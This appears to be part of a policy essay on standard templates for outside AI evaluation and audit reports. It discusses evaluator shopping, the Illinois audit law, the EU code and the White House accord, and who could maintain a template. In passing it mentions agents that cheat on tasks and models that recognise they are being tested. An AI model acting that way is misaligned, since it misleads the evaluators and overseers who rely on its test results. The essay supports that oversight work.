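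A better reply is to ask for things that are hard to fake. For example, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which describes a model's risks and how the developer assessed them. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so developers can't show only the best runs. But five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, five samples have about a 41% chance of including at least one such run, while 30 samples have a 96% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

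Evaluators can also choose their own measures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the criteria rather than just check the approach a company has already selected, and to protect those criteria from gaming. A developer can't easily prepare for a measure it doesn't know about. But if every evaluator picks a different measure, their reports are harder to compare.

### Shopping for an evaluator

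Developers usually choose and pay their evaluators. If readers can't tell lenient evaluators from strict ones, a strict evaluator gains little from being strict and may lose work. A loose template makes this worse, because it lets a lenient evaluator leave out the facts that would reveal a weak test.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system and might not know that the firm helped design the safeguards it tested. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who can do this work could bring it business. Still, the example is realistic, and an ordinary benchmark form would have no field for either problem.

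Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts the public never sees. These are reasons to expect evaluator shopping, but they don't show how common it is. Readers would have trouble detecting it because outside evaluators rarely disclose in their reports how the developer selected them.

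Evaluator shopping can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a competent evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 40% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires three who work independently and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 78% (1 − 0.6³). Details of the published test would not reveal this, so the template would need a field where the developer lists the other evaluators it hired to examine the same claim and what happened to their reports.

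A strict template therefore works well against omissions but only partly against evaluator shopping, because a lenient evaluator could fill in every field truthfully and still run an easy test. Comparable reports might help developers find the lenient evaluators, although buyers and officials would have the same information.

Brundage and colleagues propose other remedies for shopping, mostly in the contract:

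- standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't offer work to whoever accepts the weakest terms
- cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction
- ways of paying auditors that make them depend less on the companies they audit.

To address both box-ticking and evaluator shopping, they propose keeping the goals stable and letting the methods change. They set out eight principles, including independence, deep access and clear communication, as a long-term vision, and leave auditors free to choose their methods and adjust the scope. This is sensible, but a developer could press an auditor to use that freedom to narrow the scope. The audit report should therefore state every change of scope and who asked for it.

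### Time taken from testing

An evaluator with a fixed deadline has to take the time for a longer report from other work, probably testing or reading transcripts. Small evaluators are affected most, because they have fewer people and can't spread the time spent learning a new form over many reports.

The closest measurements of how long reporting takes are from financial auditing, where partners said the free section of the report took between 1% and 2% of audit hours. Figures from AI evaluation would be the best evidence. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating another team's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power, but it gives no numbers and is describing testing rather than reporting.

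Four people testing a model for ten business days work 320 hours in total. Two per cent of that is about six hours, which seems manageable. For two people with only one week, the same six hours are about 8% of their time. Setup could take much longer. Smaller audit firms needed 700 hours on average, which would occupy both people for almost nine weeks. An AI template might need far less preparation, but a short form won't necessarily be quick to adopt.

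Part of the burden is avoidable. Testing software already records the model version, the token budget and the number of attempts, so it could fill in those fields. Evaluators would then spend their time on the items that need judgement, such as limitations. The EU code says that the detail in reporting should be proportionate to the risk, and that small developers should have simpler ways to comply. A template could make similar allowances for small evaluators, as long as they still complete the core items.

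Longer deadlines would help too. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, twice as long as METR had for its five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The code describes this as time to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluation and doesn't mention writing the report, so evaluators may need to negotiate separate time for that.

A shared template can also save time. An evaluator whose results go to a developer, the AI Office and a state regulator might otherwise have to write three reports with much the same content.

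### Standardising too early

Some people accept that a template would be useful eventually but think it's too soon to write one. They argue that evaluation methods are immature, so a template written now would preserve bad habits, and organisations that had built their procedures around it would resist changing it.

NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing gives several reasons for caution besides the speed of change. Evaluators often can't test an AI system piece by piece, because its parts affect each other in unpredictable ways. Some objectives are too vague to turn into testable criteria. Results go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. NIST moved its summary of specific testing methods to an appendix, partly because some weren't mature.

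These are good reasons not to standardise how evaluators test, but they apply much less to how evaluators report. NIST itself wants to standardise some things now, starting with vocabulary. It notes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with how other fields use the term. It also considers communication and documentation especially important when evaluators pass their results to others.

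Detailed reports are more necessary when methods are immature. A laboratory that measures lead in water can name a published method, and other chemists will know what it did. An AI evaluator who invents a test for deception has to describe it, because readers have no published method to look up.

The argument is stronger against template fields that ask for particular measures. A template designed around multiple-choice tests would probably have asked for the number of questions, but not for an agent's token budget or signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Evaluators could have filled it in completely and still left out the information that came to matter most.

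### The Frontier Model Forum's request

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST to put separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix to its standard. The Forum compared such AI with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray software has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so an evaluator can specify in advance what to test. A general-purpose model can be given almost any request, and its dangerous abilities may be hard to anticipate.

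This supports a separate module for advanced models, and the Forum says the guidance should extend established testing standards rather than replace them. The Forum doesn't ask for reporting standards to be delayed. Its technical report says a lack of technical standards makes assessments hard to compare, and calls for more standard ways to conduct, document and report them.

However, the Forum represents the developers, and it asked NIST to draw on the Forum's own reports for the guidance. It also wants evaluators to consider marginal risk in many cases, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already make possible. This measure is useful, but it can make a model look less risky if competitors have already released equally dangerous ones. If 60% of novices complete a hazardous task with a new model and 55% do so with an existing one, the marginal figure is only five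 percentage points. A template should include a field for each of these three numbers.

### What the new rules require

Delaying standardisation also has drawbacks, because governments and companies have already started to require outside reports. The three most relevant sets of rules differ greatly in what they specify.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
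| What developers must do | Get an independent audit every year from 2028 | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Use qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Required content of the outsider's report | Seven items | None in the published deadlines | None in the measure on external reports |
| Required form | A lead auditor's signature, but no set headings or wording | None in the published deadlines | None; the developer can supply a link |
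| Legal force | Fines | Voluntary | One way for developers to show compliance with EU law |

Illinois comes closest to setting a template. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first US law to require audits of large AI developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies to developers of the largest models that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, requires the auditor's report to include:

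1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports and audits
2. any material departures from it, with the reasons and recommendations for improvement
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to apply them
4. the people who worked on the audit
5. any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
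6. the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature.

The list resembles the core items in the general formats, but it is written for a compliance audit. An auditor could satisfy it without running any tests on a model. If the auditor does run tests, the list has no specific item for the model version, number of attempts or margin of error. It also has no item for evidence the auditor requested but didn't get, or for when the findings expire. The law's definitions don't cover "substantially complied", so two auditors could reasonably interpret it differently.

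Illinois limits evaluator shopping. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor, and the law's audit rules don't require it to rotate auditors or explain why it replaced one.

The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, but nobody has to say whether the redacted text affects the conclusions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may know little more than the public about what was removed.

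Auditors also have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience. If so, the house style of two or three firms could become the standard by default.

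The White House accord is much less specific. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the accord's six signatories accepted in December. By the end of the year, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these commitments covers a report by the auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

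Desai complains that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants the reports to set out their scope, limitations and material findings, which amounts to a short template.

The EU code requires developers to describe in their Model Report how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's best performance, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human ones. If an outside evaluator took part, the developer attaches any available report, subject to confidentiality, and lets the evaluator keep control over its publication. The measure doesn't specify what the attached report must contain.

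The developer must also explain its choice of evaluator using the code's qualification criteria, such as expertise in the risk and experience with evaluations. This makes evaluator shopping a little harder, although the developer doesn't have to name the evaluators it rejected. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify that decision. The code allows it if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

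Evaluators can use a common template under all of these rules. An auditor in Illinois could add fields to the seven items, and an evaluator in Europe could attach a report in any format. Someone needs to offer them a template fairly soon, because later reports are likely to copy the first ones written under these rules. Copying can lock in bad practice just as a template can, and nobody is responsible for correcting bad practice that spreads this way.

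### Versions, review dates and expiry clauses

A template is less likely to preserve immature practice if there is a routine process for revising it. The EU code's rules for updating Model Reports would work well for the template too. Under those rules, each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. For its most capable models, a developer has to provide an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed. Some events require an earlier update, including a serious incident or an advance in evaluation methods that casts doubt on the old assessment.

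Evaluators would state which version of the template they used, as authors who follow TRIPOD-LLM do. Maintainers could review the core every two years and the modules for agents and propensities every six months, since evaluation methods in those areas change quickly.

An expiry clause goes further than a review date. A new field might last for two years and then become optional unless the maintainers showed that readers used it and renewed it. Nobody would have to campaign to remove useless fields. But if renewal needed broad agreement, a few developers could get rid of a field they found awkward by withholding their votes. Items on access, payment and redactions should therefore stay until the maintainers vote to remove them.

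Changing a definition in a template breaks comparisons between older and newer results. Suppose the first version of a template counts every completed task as a success, and the second excludes tasks on which the agent cheated. Last year's model scored 60% under the first version and this year's scores 58% under the second, so the newer model looks slightly worse. If the evaluator rescores last year's transcripts under the new definition and gets 50%, the newer model is eight points better. Evaluators should report results under both definitions for a while after such a change, or at least keep the transcripts.

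The findings, like the template, need dates. Brundage and colleagues suggest regular deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, along with new reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of fast-changing systems. Desai describes a commercial version, a certificate for AI agents that accompanies a SOC 2 report and requires new tests every quarter. A report could likewise give its jailbreak results an early expiry date and its governance findings a later one.

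Legislation is harder to revise. From January 2029, the Illinois emergency management agency will report each year on developments in AI safety and recommend any updates to the law, but the legislature would have to pass them. The seven items could therefore stay the same for years. The reference to generally accepted standards is more flexible, because auditors' duties would change as those standards did. The agency can also accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of the state requirements, if the federal audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent.

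A law could require auditors to use the current version of an outside template. This would keep the requirements up to date, but it would give the template's maintainers power over what companies must legally disclose. If the law named one fixed version, legislators would keep that power but would have to amend the law to adopt each new version.

### Who could maintain a template

NIST has the technical staff and already publishes guidance on reporting benchmark results, but it doesn't expect to maintain its proposed testing standard. It plans to submit the draft to an American committee, which could propose it to ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. After that, NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor. An international standard would have authority in many countries, but its maintainers might struggle to correct a flawed field within months.

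The other candidates have different weaknesses:

- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has government members from several continents and has worked on this question since 2025. It has no authority over private evaluators, though, and its members haven't agreed on how flexible a template should be.
- The Frontier Model Forum knows what developers can realistically provide, but its members would be writing the rules for reports about themselves.
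- The AI Evaluator Forum, which produced AEF-1, knows how evaluators work. Its members might avoid fields that expose their own shortcuts, and some depend on developers for access.
- The nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would have authority over auditors, and they want it to be able to innovate as quickly as private companies do. Nobody has created it yet.

The Network is probably the best available maintainer for the core, because its members don't sell evaluations or develop the models. Specialists could maintain the modules, with evaluators writing the one on red-teaming and researchers who run trials writing the one on uplift studies. Developers should be able to comment on every draft, since they know which questions they can't answer safely, but they shouldn't be able to veto the fields that describe their own conduct.
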